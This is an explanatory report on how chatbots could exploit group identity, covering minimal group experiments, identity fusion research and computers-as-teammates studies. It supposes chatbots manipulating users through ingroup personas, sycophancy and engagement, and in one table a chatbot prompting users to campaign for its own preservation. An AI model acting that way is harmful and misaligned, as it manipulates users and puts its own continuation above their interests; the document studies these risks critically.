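# Risks of AI systems that cultivate group identity and belonging in users

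## Group identity and the ways a chatbot could act on it

A chatbot is a computer program that converses in ordinary language, and more than a billion people now use AI systems of this general kind. A chatbot can give users information and also treat them as members of a group. Suppose a dairy farmer asks whether a proposed limit on fertilizer will cut the farm's income. The chatbot gives a sensible estimate of the cost, then adds that "people like us" never get a say in such rules. The phrase doesn't improve the estimate, but it puts the farmer and the chatbot in a group that excludes the officials who wrote the rule.

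Psychologists call the group a person counts as "us" the ingroup, and a group they count as "them" an outgroup. The worry is that chatbots that talk in these terms, over months with one user or across millions of users, could change what people believe, how long they keep using the chatbot and what they are willing to do. Most of the theory behind this worry is about interactions between people and predates chatbots by decades.

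### How a person comes to think as a group member

*An Integrative Theory of Intergroup Conflict* (Tajfel and Turner, 1979) set out what became known as social identity theory. Tajfel and Turner defined a social identity as the part of a person's self-image that comes from belonging to a group. They placed social behaviour on a range from purely interpersonal, where individual character and shared history determine how people act, to purely intergroup, where group membership does. A conversation between old friends is close to the first extreme, and a battle between opposing armies is close to the second. They assumed that people want to think well of themselves, that some of this self-regard depends on their groups, and that they judge a group by comparing it with others. People therefore have a motive to want their own group to compare favourably, even when nothing material is at stake.

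The farmer may also be a parent, a Catholic and a football supporter. In the 1980s, Turner and others developed self-categorization theory, which deals with how one such identity takes over at a given moment. Seaborn (2025) explains the main terms in *Social Identity in Human-Agent Interaction*, a primer for researchers who work on robots and chatbots. An identity is salient when it is prominent in the person's mind. It becomes salient more easily if it is accessible, because something has just cued it or the person uses it every day. It also has to fit the situation. Fit depends largely on contrast, and theorists often express it as the ratio of the average difference a person sees between members and outsiders to the average difference they see among members. If farmers seem to disagree with officials about fertilizer far more than they disagree with one another, "farmer" fits. On a question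 that divides farmers as much as everyone else, the ratio falls to about one and the category doesn't explain the disagreement.

When a group identity is salient, people see themselves less as individuals and more as typical examples of the group. Self-categorization theorists call this depersonalization. It differs from identity fusion, in which people feel at one with a group but keep a strong sense of their personal self. In depersonalization, people's attitudes shift, at least for a while, toward what they believe the group's norms are, and the members who seem most typical gain influence over the rest.

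A chatbot's reply could affect each of these steps. Mentioning farmers makes the category accessible, setting farmers against officials improves the fit, and a remark about what farmers think supplies the norm. But Tajfel and Turner insisted that a label from outside is not enough, because the person must have made the membership part of their self-image. Seaborn adds that people sometimes reject the identity cues built into an artificial agent, and a farmer may well reject a chatbot that presents itself as a fellow farmer.

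### The minimal group experiments

In *Social categorization and intergroup behaviour*, Tajfel, Billig and colleagues (1971) tested whether people would favour their own group when they had nothing personal to gain and no earlier hostility to act on. In one version, they showed schoolboys pairs of abstract paintings by Klee and Kandinsky, asked which they preferred, and told each boy privately that he belonged to the "Klee group" or the "Kandinsky group". In another, the boys guessed how many dots had flashed on a screen. The researchers in fact assigned the groups at random, and no boy knew who else was in his group. The samples were small, with 64 boys in the dots version, according to Age of the Sage's *Intergroup Discrimination Experiments*, and 48 in the paintings version, according to the same website's *discrimination between social groups study*.

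Each boy then worked through a booklet, dividing real money between two others whom he knew only by code number and group. He could never pay himself. Brown's textbook *Prejudice* reproduces two of the grids the boys chose from. One offered 14 pairs of payments, running from 18 for a Klee member and 5 for a Kandinsky member to the reverse. Every pair added up to 23, so the boys were deciding only how to split a fixed sum. Over 70 per cent made choices that favoured their own group. The average choice of a Klee member lay between 14/9 and 13/10, a gap of about 4 points out of a possible 13, which is closer to an even split than to the extreme.

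In the other grid, a boy could put his own group ahead only by accepting fewer points for it. At one end, a Kandinsky member could award 19 points to someone in his own group and 25 to someone in the Klee group. At the other end, the awards were 7 and 1. The average choice fell between 13/13 and 12/11, so the boys gave up six or seven points for their own side to keep the other side from getting more.

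An obvious objection is that the boys did what they thought the experimenters wanted. Tajfel and Turner replied that reports collected after the sessions showed no shared idea of the "right" way to behave, and that only a tiny minority had guessed the hypothesis. They also asked why, if a hint was enough, it produced favouritism so much more easily than fairness or random choice. Their reply is reasonable, but it leaves open how much of the effect is a learned habit of treating groups as teams.

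A newer objection comes from *Unequal resource division occurs in the absence of group division and identity*, which describes seven preregistered experiments with over 1,400 people and no groups. Participants divided resources with one other person who had made the same or a different estimate, preferred the same or a different painting, or got the same or a different result from a coin flip. In the experiments that measured the amount, they awarded 43.1% more money to a person who matched them than to one who differed. Tajfel and Turner had relied on random assignment to rule out similarity as the explanation for favoring one's own group, but random assignment can't rule it out if people reward even a matching coin flip. A chatbot can claim similarity ("I feel the same way") or group membership ("people like us"), and an experiment that uses both phrases cannot show which one had the effect.

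The size of the bias is easier to settle than its cause. *In-group favoritism in cooperation* (2014) is a meta-analysis that pools many experiments in which people could cooperate at some cost to themselves. They cooperated more with ingroup than with outgroup members, by d = 0.32, where d is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individuals vary. If the scores follow bell curves, a randomly chosen person facing an ingroup partner will cooperate more than a randomly chosen person facing an outgroup partner about 59 times in 100, compared with 50 if there were no bias. A group label had some effect even when people simply handed out money (d = 0.19), and the effect was about twice as large when each person's outcome depended on the other's choice (d = 0.42).

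*Minimal Group Effect*, an open-textbook chapter by Sánchez-Zavala, Corral Frías and Lucas, describes other factors that affect the strength of the bias. It grows when researchers make the group identity more salient (for instance, by suggesting that members share a common fate), prime loyalty, or portray the outgroup as immoral, and it shrinks when they stress equality. A chatbot could do all of this in text, which is one reason to take the chatbot case seriously. The chapter also describes a 20-country study that found favouritism in every country, though its strength varied. This matters because most of the earlier subjects were white, middle-class university students in rich countries.

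*Copy the In-group* examines copying, which is closer to persuasion than dividing money is. In an online learning game, 540 adults in minimal groups preferred to copy members of their own group. This preference outweighed how reliable, warm or competent the other players seemed, and it was stronger when information about others was scarce. The result comes from a game among people, but it suggests that a source that passes as an ingroup member could gain influence without being better informed.

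### Favouring one's own group without hostility to others

People who value their own group do not necessarily dislike outsiders. Brewer (1999), in *The Psychology of Prejudice*, argued that attachment to an ingroup comes first psychologically and that hostility needs further causes. Her best evidence came from a survey of 30 ethnic groups in East Africa. Almost all of them rated themselves above the others on traits such as honesty and friendliness, but how highly a group rated itself had essentially no correlation with how much distance it kept from others.

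Brewer also cited experiments in which the bias nearly vanished when people handed out penalties instead of rewards. That part of her case has not held up as well. Tajfel and colleagues had reported favouritism in both, and Sánchez-Zavala and colleagues describe mixed results, with few studies confirming the difference. Ingroup affection alone also doesn't explain why the boys gave up points to stop the other side from getting more. But the 2014 meta-analysis supports Brewer's main point, because it attributes the gap in cooperation to favouring the ingroup rather than putting down the outgroup.

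In Brewer's account, attachment to a group turns into hostility mainly because of perceived threat, together with a belief that the group's moral rules bind everyone. She cites a South African study in which Black Africans who identified more strongly with their own group felt more negatively about Afrikaners, the group they saw themselves in conflict with. Their identification did not correlate with their attitudes to English-speaking whites. By this account, a chatbot that tells users "they are coming for people like us" is more likely to provoke hostility than one that says "people like us work hard", although both messages appeal to the ingroup.

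Even mild favouritism can do harm. Greenwald and Pettigrew (2014) argue that it plausibly accounts for more discrimination in the contemporary United States than hostility does. An employer who does favours only for familiar sorts of people excludes others without disliking them.

### What shapes a chatbot's replies

Most current chatbots run on a large language model, which generates text piece by piece, picking from the continuations that training has made likely. Developers first train the model on a large body of text, much of it by people writing as members of some group. They then fine-tune it on examples and ratings of good replies. *The Generative Identity Initiative* (Tran, 2024) notes that developers of companion chatbots, those designed or marketed for friendship, romance or emotional support, may fine-tune them to produce warm, affirming and inquisitive text. Training on ratings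 can also make a model sycophantic, meaning that it tends to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. The operator, meaning whoever runs the service, adds a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the user usually cannot see. The prompt can set a persona, which is the identity, voice and background that the chatbot presents. Many services also have a memory, which stores details from past conversations for use in later ones. XiaoIce, a Chinese companion chatbot, kept its replies consistent with what it had stored about each user (Tran, 2024). The "us" in the farmer's conversation could therefore have come from a system prompt that specified a rural persona, from a stored note about the farm, or from training text in which people who discuss fertilizer tend to write "we".

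### Four routes, three aims and three sources

Tran's report for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, is an early statement of the concern. It came out of a year of interviews and working-group meetings with technologists, academics and policy specialists. The group pointed out that older platforms selected content for each user from a common pool, whereas a chatbot creates text that only one person sees. People targeted together by a propaganda campaign could at least compare what they had seen and organize against it. The group feared that private conversations affirming each user's story might deepen divisions and create "new in-groups".

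The report describes its method as hypothesis-building, and it measured none of this. The reasoning also has a gap. Tajfel and Turner defined a group as individuals who see themselves as members of the same category and agree to some degree about its worth. One person alone with a chatbot does not meet that definition. A new ingroup needs other users who come to see themselves in the same way, and private conversation by itself does not supply them.

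A chatbot could act on group identity in four ways. It can appeal to a group the user already belongs to, as when it tells a farmer what a rule means for farmers. It can pose as a member of that group. It can provide a feeling of belonging itself, so that the user's relationship with it meets some of the needs a group would meet. Or it can become the centre of a new group of people who share an attachment to it. Brewer's theory bears on the last two. She holds that isolation arouses a need for inclusion, and that small, distinctive groups satisfy people best because they also set their members apart. If she is right, lonely users should be the most receptive, and a small group devoted to a chatbot should form stronger bonds among its members than a mass audience could.

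Each route can serve three aims. Persuasion changes what someone believes, engagement keeps them using the product, and mobilization gets people who already sympathize with a cause to act for it. The examples below are invented.

| Route | Persuasion | Engagement | Mobilization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appeals to an existing group | Presents a tax as bad for farmers | Offers daily news about "your side" | Tells a union member that colleagues are turning out to vote |
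| Poses as a member | Argues against the tax as a fellow farmer | Talks football as a fellow fan at any hour | Claims to be joining the march too |
| Supplies belonging | Gives political advice after months of friendship | Tells the user that it missed them | Asks the user to sign a petition as a favour |
| Becomes the centre of a new group | Produces ideas that its users adopt as a creed | Gives users a name and a shared history | Prompts users to campaign for the chatbot's preservation |

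Radicalization, in which a person comes to hold extremist beliefs or to accept or use violence for a cause, could involve several of these cells at once.

The same sentence from a chatbot can also have three different sources. A hostile operator, such as a covert political campaign, may write the persona on purpose. A commercial incentive can lead to similar text without anyone intending to manipulate a group, because a company that earns more from long use has reason to keep whatever makes users return. A member of Tran's working group remarked that good therapists try to make themselves unnecessary, which would be bad for a business that profits from scale. The language may also be an unintended effect of training. An investigator can rarely tell these sources apart from a transcript alone, and would need the system prompt, the company's internal targets or a comparison between versions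 of the model. The remedy depends on the source, since removing a hostile operator's account does not change a habit that the model picked up in training.

### How studies measure the effects

Experiments on persuasion often report results in percentage points, the difference between two percentages. If support for the fertilizer limit falls from 44% to 40%, it has dropped by 4 percentage points, which is a relative drop of about 9%. Relative figures usually sound larger. The 43.1% in the sameness experiments is a relative figure that compares two amounts of money. It does not mean that 43.1% of people discriminated.

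Standardized effect sizes such as d let readers compare studies that used different scales, but they do not show whether an effect matters in practice. A d of 0.1 on voting intention across an electorate could matter more than a d of 0.5 on how friendly a chatbot seems.

A confidence interval shows how uncertain an estimate from a sample is. If a study were repeated 100 times, about 95 of the resulting 95% intervals would contain the true value. An estimated rise of 4 points is fair evidence of some increase if the interval runs from 1 to 7, but if it runs from −2 to 10, the estimate is compatible with either no effect or a large one.

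Researchers usually measure feelings about groups with a feeling thermometer, on which people rate a group from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm). A common measure of affective polarization is a person's rating of their own political side minus their rating of the other side. Someone who rates their own party at 80 and the rival party at 20 has a gap of 60. A chatbot could shrink that gap to 50 by making the person ten degrees warmer toward the rival party or ten degrees cooler toward their own, so studies need to report the two ratings separately.

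## Identity fusion and willingness to make sacrifices for a group

The schoolboys in the minimal group experiments gave up a few points to put their side ahead, but some people say they would die for their group. After the attacks on New York in 2001 and Madrid in 2004, the psychologists William Swann and Ángel Gómez looked for an explanation in research on social identity, but found that it dealt mainly with prejudice and discrimination. They proposed that some people reach a different state, which they called identity fusion, in which they feel at one with a group. Swann, Klein and Gómez (2024) recount this history in *Comprehensive Identity fusion theory (CIFT)* and revise the theory, which now also covers fusion with values, ideologies and individual people.

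A chatbot that could produce identity fusion would be more dangerous than one that produced mild favouritism towards a group. Whether a chatbot could produce fusion depends largely on what causes it, and psychologists know less about that than about which people say they would die for their group.

### How fusion differs from identifying with a group

Swann and Gómez argued that a fused person's sense of being a particular individual stays active and works together with the group identity, so the person sees the group's aims as something to act on personally. They denied that fused people undergo depersonalization, the shift toward seeing oneself as a typical member. If farmers are angry about a fertilizer limit, one who identifies strongly with other farmers may join a protest once others are going, while a fused farmer would be more likely to act alone.

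The two states also tie people to a group differently. Identification attaches them to a category whose members are more or less interchangeable, which is why the boys could favour a "Klee group" they had never met. Fused people also feel bound to fellow members as individuals, much as they do to relatives. *When group membership gets personal* (2012), the first full statement of the theory, distinguishes local fusion, with a small group whose members know one another, from extended fusion, in which people apply family-like feelings to strangers in a large group such as a nation.

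Experiments reviewed by Swann and colleagues suggest that the personal self stays active in strongly fused people. In some, researchers gave people feedback about their personal qualities that was more positive than their view of themselves. Strongly fused people then became more willing to fight or die for their group, apparently to reassert who they were, while weakly fused people did not. In others, riding exercise bikes, running sprints or playing dodgeball made strongly fused high-school students more inclined to give their own money to a group member in need. If the group identity had replaced the personal one, neither a challenge to someone's self-image nor a raised heart rate should have had much effect on loyalty to the group.

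### Pictures and questionnaires

The first fusion scale consists of five pictures of a small circle for the self and a larger one for the group, ranging from no overlap to the small circle lying entirely inside the large one. People pick the picture that best matches their relationship with a named group, and researchers count them as fused only if they pick the last. In early studies, about 40% of Spaniards picked it for their country, compared with about 20% of Americans.

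*On the Nature of Identity Fusion* (Gómez, Brooks and colleagues, 2011) introduced a seven-item verbal scale. The items include "I am one with my country" and statements about feeling strong because of one's country and making it stronger. People usually rate each item from 0 to 6. The items about strength reflect the idea that fused people both draw strength from the group and feel responsible for adding to it. By contrast, a typical item from an identification scale is "When someone criticises [group], it feels like a personal insult." The picture scale also has an on-screen version, in which people drag the small circle toward the large one.

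These scales do not pick out the same people. The picture scale sorts people into fused and not fused. On the verbal scale, "strongly fused" is relative and can mean only that someone scored higher than others in the sample. In *Shared dysphoric experiences activate identity fusion, but not forever*, Bautista, Fregenal and colleagues (2025) report surveys of Spaniards in six different years, in which the average fusion score never exceeded 2.72 out of 6. They concede that such scores may indicate a weak connection with the country rather than fusion as the theory describes it.

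### The runaway-train experiments

Philosophers have long used a puzzle in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone else dies. In *Dying and Killing for One's Group*, Swann et al. (2010) changed the puzzle so that the participant could be the one who dies. They ran four online studies with Spaniards, who first completed the picture scale for Spain.

| Choice offered | Participants | Fused who chose to die | Non-fused who chose to die |
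|---|---|---|---|
| Jump in front of the trolley, or let five Spaniards die | 62 | 75% | 24% |
| Die to save five Europeans, divert the trolley onto one Spaniard, or let the five die | 207 | 63% | 24% |
| Die to save five Europeans, die to save five Americans, or do nothing | 66 | 88% | 10% |
| Push aside a Spaniard who is about to die killing five terrorists and take his place, or let him jump | 171 | 63% | 4% |

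The fourth scenario is the most revealing because the terrorists would die whatever the participant did. Most fused people still wanted to kill them themselves, which fits the claim that fusion works through personal agency. In the third scenario, nobody chose to die for the Americans. Fused participants rated Americans about as warmly as non-fused participants did, so dislike doesn't explain this result. This fits Brewer's view that attachment to an ingroup doesn't require hostility to outsiders. A standard measure of group identification did not predict participants' choices in any of the four studies.

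The samples were small, though. The 75% in the first study was 18 of 24 people, all of whom made their choice on a web page.

Swann, Gómez and colleagues (2014) reported seven more experiments in *Contemplating the Ultimate Sacrifice*. They first asked 41 students whether it was more moral to die to save five compatriots or to stay alive at their expense, and 90% said dying. When 622 other students had to choose for themselves, only 31% would flip a switch to send a train onto their own track and save the five, and 50% would die rather than lure five compatriots to their deaths. Each extra point on the verbal fusion scale roughly doubled the odds of choosing to die. So fusion seems to affect whether people act on a moral belief that nearly everyone shares. When the five were foreigners instead of Spaniards, fusion with Spain made no difference.

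The later experiments suggest that strongly fused people decide by feeling. Being hurried made them more willing to die but made weakly fused people less willing. Weakly fused people were also more willing when their death would save more lives, whereas strongly fused people ignored the number. Strongly fused people did not care less about staying alive, but they were more devoted to saving fellow members, and this devotion statistically accounted for the whole effect of fusion on their choices. However, the devotion questionnaire included the statement "I would kill to save members of my group", so it measured nearly the same thing as the choices it was used to explain.

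### What brings fusion about

The best-developed explanation of identity fusion is shared intense experience, especially painful experience. People who go through an event such as combat, a disaster or a harsh initiation keep thinking about it until it becomes part of how they understand themselves. *Shared Negative Experiences Lead to Identity Fusion via Personal Reflection* presents evidence for this step. People also believe that other members of the group went through it too. The same experience then defines both them and the group, so the boundary between self and group becomes harder to draw.

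*The evolution of extreme cooperation via shared dysphoric experiences* suggests why people might have evolved to respond this way. Its mathematical model shows that self-sacrificing help for a group can evolve if individuals help on the condition that they have shared earlier experiences. Tests among military veterans, fraternity and sorority members, football fans, martial artists and twins supported the links from shared pain to fusion and from fusion to willingness to fight and die.

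In the best-known field study, from the Libyan revolution of 2011, Whitehouse and colleagues (2014) surveyed 179 men from four battalions in Misrata as the war was ending. The sample included both front-line fighters and people who repaired vehicles or drove ambulances. *Libyan bands of brothers show how deeply humans bond in adversity*, the team's own account in The Conversation, reports that 97% of the front-line fighters were fused with their battalion on the picture scale and 99% with their families. Because nearly everyone was at the top of the scale, asking which bond was stronger was more informative. Of the front-line fighters, 45% chose the battalion over the family, compared with 28% of the non-fighters. Only 1% of those surveyed were fused with ordinary Libyans who supported the revolution but had not joined a battalion.

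Combat may have caused that difference of 17 percentage points, but the researchers point out that the men who bonded most readily may instead have been the ones who ended up at the front together. A single survey at the end cannot distinguish between these explanations.

Bautista and colleagues tracked identity fusion through crises in Spain and Ukraine. In Spain, they surveyed 22,826 people between 2017 and 2022, with different people each year. Average fusion with the country rose from 2.31 in 2019 to 2.72 in 2020, the first year of the pandemic, and was back to 2.21 in 2022. In Ukraine, they measured fusion as the overlap between on-screen circles, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average was 0.71 shortly before Russia's full-scale invasion, 0.89 during the first offensive and 0.72 eight months later. Fusion with democracy rose and fell in the same way. None of these samples was representative,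 and other things also changed, such as how people judged their governments.

To test for a causal effect, the same researchers randomly assigned 423 students to write about either the hardest months of the pandemic or their last trip to work or school. The students who recalled the pandemic averaged 2.59 on fusion with Spain, compared with 2.37 for the others. Bautista and colleagues report this as a clear result (F = 15.14). But the averages and standard deviations they give imply an F of about 3.3, which falls short of the usual threshold for significance. At least one of the published figures must therefore be wrong, and the experiment is weak evidence until someone repeats it.

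The other main explanation is that people come to believe group members share an essence, usually a biological one. Signs of deep similarity, such as common ancestry or physical resemblance, lead people to think of fellow members as kin, whom they feel a duty to protect. *Fusing concept to theory*, a review for crime researchers, cites experiments in which drawing attention to shared biological traits increased this sense of kinship, which in turn increased willingness to fight or die for the group. It also cites studies finding that identical twins are more fused with each other than fraternal twins are, and more willing to die for each other. In *What Makes a Group Worth Dying for*, Swann, Buhrmester and colleagues report that perceived family ties also link fusion to endorsement of extreme sacrifice across many countries.

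More recently, Gomez (2024) proposes in *Feeling Understood fosters identity fusion* that people fuse with those who understand them. The proposal builds on evidence that people want others to see them as they see themselves, even when that means passing up a chance to feel good about themselves.

Swann and Gómez at first called fusion irrevocable but now call it resilient. Its rise and fall in Spain and Ukraine counts against the original claim. Earlier work on Spaniards' reactions to national setbacks, including a corruption scandal in the royal family, found that average fusion fell, but the people who had been most fused before tended to remain the most fused. Both findings could be true, since a crisis might raise or lower everyone's score without changing who scores highest.

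### How well fusion predicts sacrifice

*How identity fusion predicts extreme pro-group orientations* (Varmann, Kruse and colleagues, 2023) pooled 90 studies with 36,880 participants. The research team included Gómez and other developers of identity fusion theory. The average correlation with extreme support for a group was r = 0.50 for fusion (95% confidence interval 0.46 to 0.53) and r = 0.37 for social identification. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one measure that goes with variation in the other, which is about 25% for fusion and 14% for social identification.

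Fusion correlated most strongly with support for extreme collective action, such as joining violent protests (0.61, from only seven results), and least strongly with hostility to outgroups (0.43). Results varied between studies far more than chance would explain, and neither the type of group nor the choice of scale accounted for much of this variation. Eighty per cent of the results came from Spain or the United States.

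An r of 0.50 is large for psychology, but it mostly reflects what people say they would do, because nearly all the studies used questionnaires about intentions. Many people who say they would die for their group would not do it. Varmann and colleagues reply that jihadists in prison were more fused, and had made costlier sacrifices, than Muslims imprisoned for crimes unrelated to terrorism. This shows that people who have made real sacrifices can score high on fusion, but not that the fusion came first, because years in a militant group could produce it. The students who gave their own money are better evidence that fusion comes first, though they had much less at stake.

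It is less clear whether fusion makes people more willing to sacrifice for a group. Most of the pooled studies measured fusion and its supposed effects at the same time, so a third factor could have produced both, and Varmann and colleagues say the average is probably inflated. The laboratory experiments do not fully solve this problem. In the exercise studies, researchers randomly assigned people to run sprints but could not randomly assign them to be fused. The experiments on shared biological traits come closer to a causal test because researchers changed people's sense of kinship and found a change in willingness to fight.

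Some psychologists doubt that fusion is distinct from identification. Vignoles, whom Varmann and colleagues quote, argued in 2018 that a feeling of oneness with a group is already central to identification. Defenders of the distinction cite a factor analysis of answers from 1,000 people, in which the fusion items formed one cluster and the identification items another. The verbal fusion scale's correlations with three identification scales were also only 0.23, 0.26 and 0.56. The meta-analysis gives the distinction mixed support. Fusion predicted extreme attitudes better than identification did in published studies, but there was no difference in unpublished ones, which may mean that journals preferred results that favoured the theory. Among studies that measured both in the same people, fusion was the better predictor whether or not the work had been published. Yet the verbal fusion scale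 did not significantly outperform the identification scale that researchers use most often, which has unusually strong wording. It is fairly safe to conclude that people who endorse strong statements of oneness with a group are more willing to endorse extreme acts, but the evidence that they are in a distinct psychological state is weaker.

A rival account gives more weight to sacred values, which people refuse to trade for money or other benefits. Atran, Sheikh and Gomez (2014) describe a survey in a Moroccan community with links to militant jihad. Only people who were fused with a family-like group and also held Sharia, Islamic law, to be sacred were more willing than unwilling to make costly sacrifices. *Willingness to sacrifice among convicted Islamist terrorists versus violent gang members* cites interviews with front-line fighters in Iraq. The most committed fighters were more willing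 to sacrifice for their most cherished values than for their main group or family. Swann and colleagues respond that fusion has been a better predictor than sacred values in direct comparisons. But under their revised theory, people can also fuse with a value, so a fighter who would die for Sharia can count as evidence for either account. Researchers would need to specify in advance which results would favour each account.

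Most of this research is about dying and killing, which gives a lopsided picture of fusion. Bautista and colleagues mention studies in which fused people wrote letters of support after the Boston Marathon bombing. People can also fuse with a group they don't belong to. Varmann and colleagues describe foreign fighters who were more fused with the Kurds than with their own ethnic groups. *Identity fusion can foster intergroup trust and willingness to cooperate* reports that fusion can increase trust in other groups. Varmann and colleagues suggest that fusion may lead to violence only under conflict and threat. If so, a measure of how fused someone is does little to predict what they will do unless one also knows what the group demands and whether its members feel under attack.

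### Which causes a chatbot could supply

The theory allows for fusion with targets other than groups. Varmann and colleagues mention studies of fusion with a twin, a political leader, a brand, a value and an animal. Republicans who were fused with Donald Trump were the most willing to persecute minorities and political opponents if he called for it. Varmann and colleagues don't list any AI system as a target, and their literature search ended in January 2020, before today's chatbots existed. The claims about chatbots below are therefore inferred from studies of people.

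Shared experience is the hardest route for a chatbot to use to bond users to itself. The Libyan battalions grew from groups of three to five fighters who prayed, slept and fought side by side. A chatbot has no such past with a user. It can refer to earlier conversations, but only the user suffered in them. If a persona claims to have lived through the same war, the claim is false, and a user who discovers this may feel betrayed.

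A chatbot could more easily use shared experience to strengthen a user's fusion with other people. Suppose it asks the dairy farmer to describe the worst month of a drought, then describes how families on neighbouring farms went through the same thing. This prompts the farmer both to reflect on a painful event and to believe that others shared it. The pandemic experiment used a similar writing task, but even if its result holds up, the shift was only about a fifth of a point on a seven-point scale. Participants who wrote about dealings with other people were more fused than those who wrote about their private struggles (2.84 against 2.40). They chose their own topics, so this difference could reflect the kind of people they were. Still, it suggests that a chatbot that keeps returning to "what we all went through" would strengthen fusion more than one that lets the user talk only about private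 worries.

The main unknown is whether a chatbot could keep fusion high by bringing up the same hardship every day for a year, or whether the repetition would make the story stale. In Spain and Ukraine, fusion fell back as each country's crisis passed or dragged on, perhaps partly because people stopped dwelling on it together.

A chatbot can encourage users to believe that they share an essence with a group by telling them that their people share one blood, or by calling fellow members their brothers and sisters. The experiments on biological traits suggest that such language can have an effect when people accept it. A chatbot cannot plausibly claim to share that blood, so the most likely result is again stronger fusion with a human group.

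Feeling understood seems the most plausible route to fusion with the chatbot itself. A system that remembers months of conversation can describe a user in the terms the user would choose, at any hour. If Gomez is right, a shy man who thinks of himself as awkward would feel better understood by a chatbot that accepts this than by one that flatters him by calling him charming. However, the research on this route concerns fellow group members, and a user may not count a chatbot as one. Fusion also requires more than fondness for a companion chatbot. A fused user would have to agree with something like "I make it strong" as well as "I am strong because of it".

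Finally, a chatbot could introduce users to one another without any deception, which could lead to the relationships with particular people that matter so much in local fusion. Such introductions could help flood victims organize repairs or put an angry user in touch with a violent group. In both cases, the members would do most of the bonding themselves.

Researchers could test most of this with existing tools. They could randomly assign people to spend several weeks with one of three chatbots: one that retells a group's hardships, one that accurately reflects the user's self-image, or one that only answers questions. Participants would complete the verbal scale before, after and some months later. Researchers would need to ask about fusion with the group and fusion with the chatbot separately.

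### Scoring fusion from text

Some researchers have tried to detect fusion in what people write, because questionnaires are of little use when the people of interest won't answer them. In *Assessing Violence Risk among Far-Right Extremists*, Ebner, Whitehouse and colleagues searched the messages of far-right groups for signs of fusion, mainly kinship language about fellow members. They found such language in every extremist group they examined. It was especially common on Iron March, a violent neo-Nazi forum, and in discussions before the 2017 white-nationalist rally in Charlottesville. In those discussions, members looked forward to a feeling of brotherhood.

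Kinship words are only a rough guide to fusion, since monks, trade unionists and members of student fraternities also call one another brother, often out of habit. Fusion markers appeared in all the extremist groups, so an analyst can't tell from their presence alone which group will become violent.

Wright, An and Ahn (2025), in *Cognitive Linguistic Identity Fusion Score (CLIFS)*, used language models to measure fusion more finely. Their method combines word patterns from earlier research, numerical summaries of a text, a trained classifier's estimate of the level of fusion, and a search for implicit metaphors. The metaphor search uses a masked language model, which is trained to guess hidden words. Roughly, if words such as "family" fit easily where the writer mentions the group, the writer probably thinks of the group as family. The method also estimates how closely the text links the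 writer's self with the group, in each direction. In a follow-up study, *Language Predicts Identity Fusion Across Cultures and Reveals Divergent Pathways to Violence* (2026), four metaphor measures outperformed a 768-number summary.

The follow-up also reports that CLIFS had predicted fusion better than earlier methods and human annotators, and had improved the prediction of violence risk by more than 240%. The 240% figure is relative, so its importance depends on how poor the earlier predictions were, and it doesn't measure how many harmless people the method would flag. The fusion comparison used texts similar to those CLIFS was trained on. Wright and colleagues call for larger datasets that cover more cultures and kinds of group.

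Conversations with chatbots differ from forum posts because the user has no audience of fellow members to perform for and may pick up phrases from the chatbot's replies. If the chatbot says "our brothers" first and the user repeats it, a high fusion score could reflect politeness. Before anyone applied such a score to chat logs, and especially before anyone used it to screen users, researchers would need to compare it with the same users' answers to the verbal scale and with their later behavior.

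## Chatbots that present themselves as members of the user's group

A chatbot can't easily produce identity fusion, but a group label alone can produce ordinary ingroup bias. A chatbot that tells a dairy farmer it is a farmer too, or that gives an opinion on behalf of farmers, might gain some of the trust the farmer has in other farmers. The farmer usually knows the chatbot is a program, which could limit this effect. In the 1990s, researchers began testing whether this knowledge matters, using computers that could barely hold a conversation.

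### Computers as teammates

Clifford Nass and others at Stanford University argued that people apply social rules to computers even though they know computers are not people. In one experiment, people rated a computer's performance more favourably when that computer asked for the rating than when a different computer did. In *Can computers be teammates?* (1996), Nass, Fogg and Moon tested whether people would also accept a computer as a teammate.

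Fifty-six students ranked 12 items, such as a flashlight and a pistol, by their importance for surviving in a desert. They then exchanged views on each item with a computer and ranked the items again. The computer showed every student the same text. It derived its ranking from the student's by a fixed rule (for example, it put the student's second item fifth), so everyone faced the same amount of disagreement.

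The researchers told half of the students that they were on the "blue team" with a teammate called the "blue computer", and the other half that each was a "blue individual" working with a "green computer". Independently of this assignment, they told half of the students that they would receive the same evaluation as the computer, and the rest that only their own work would count.

The shared evaluation had large effects. Students who expected it felt more like part of a team, saw the computer as more similar to themselves, thought its information was better and friendlier, and moved their final rankings closer to its ranking. The published statistics imply an effect of about d = 0.88 on the rankings. The team label had no detectable effect on any of the seven measures.

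Nass and colleagues were too confident when they argued that the small sample did not explain the label's failure, on the grounds that the statistics for it were so close to zero. With 28 students on each side of the comparison, the experiment had only about a one-in-five chance of detecting an effect of d = 0.32, the average ingroup bias in the meta-analysis of cooperation between people. Even if a label worked as well on a computer as on a person, this experiment would probably have missed the effect.

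Their other, more useful explanation is that a label may work only by leading people to expect a shared fate. They had already told every student whether the computer's results would affect the student's own, so the label could add little to that expectation. This fits the same meta-analysis, in which linked outcomes strengthened the bias.

If they are right, "I'm a farmer too" matters less than "if this rule goes through, we're both finished". But a farmer could doubt the second claim, because a chatbot has nothing to lose from a fertilizer limit, whereas the students had no reason to doubt what the experimenter told them about their evaluation. A chatbot can suggest a shared fate more easily when there is some truth in it. Nass and colleagues pointed out that people depend on a computer's performance in almost any task they do with it, so a designer only has to draw attention to that dependence.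 For example, a chatbot that helps the farmer fill in a subsidy form can say "we'll get this through" without claiming to own a farm.

### Accepting and rejecting an artificial member

Later experiments, many of them with robots, have had mixed results. In one that Seaborn describes, all the robots were the same model, but people cooperated more with the robots that researchers had labeled as members of their own group, and rated them as more humanlike than robots in the other group.

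Seaborn uses "identity passing" to mean that an agent resembles members of a group closely enough for people to treat it as a member, and "identity rejection" to mean that people refuse to do so. A cue that a designer adds to create a bond can lead to rejection. In one study, Swedish participants rated a robot with a Swedish accent as less competent than robots with other accents. In another study, people who learned that robots could ignore human orders felt more negatively about robots in general, apparently because the robots threatened what sets humans apart.

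A chatbot also doesn't meet a more basic condition for group membership, because it isn't human, whatever its persona. Seaborn treats "human" as the larger category that contains groups such as farmers and Catholics. People may find it easier to change whom they count as "us", which psychologists call recategorization, when the newcomers are human.

Adding an artificial member may weaken people's identification with a group. In *Sharing a work team with robots* (2020), two samples of Americans, of 1,003 and 969 people, imagined joining a work team at a new job. Those whose imagined team included a robot identified with the team less than those whose team was all human. People may react differently to a real robot at work, but Seaborn cites a study of virtual teams with a similar result, in which people identified less with their human teammates after working with an artificial one.

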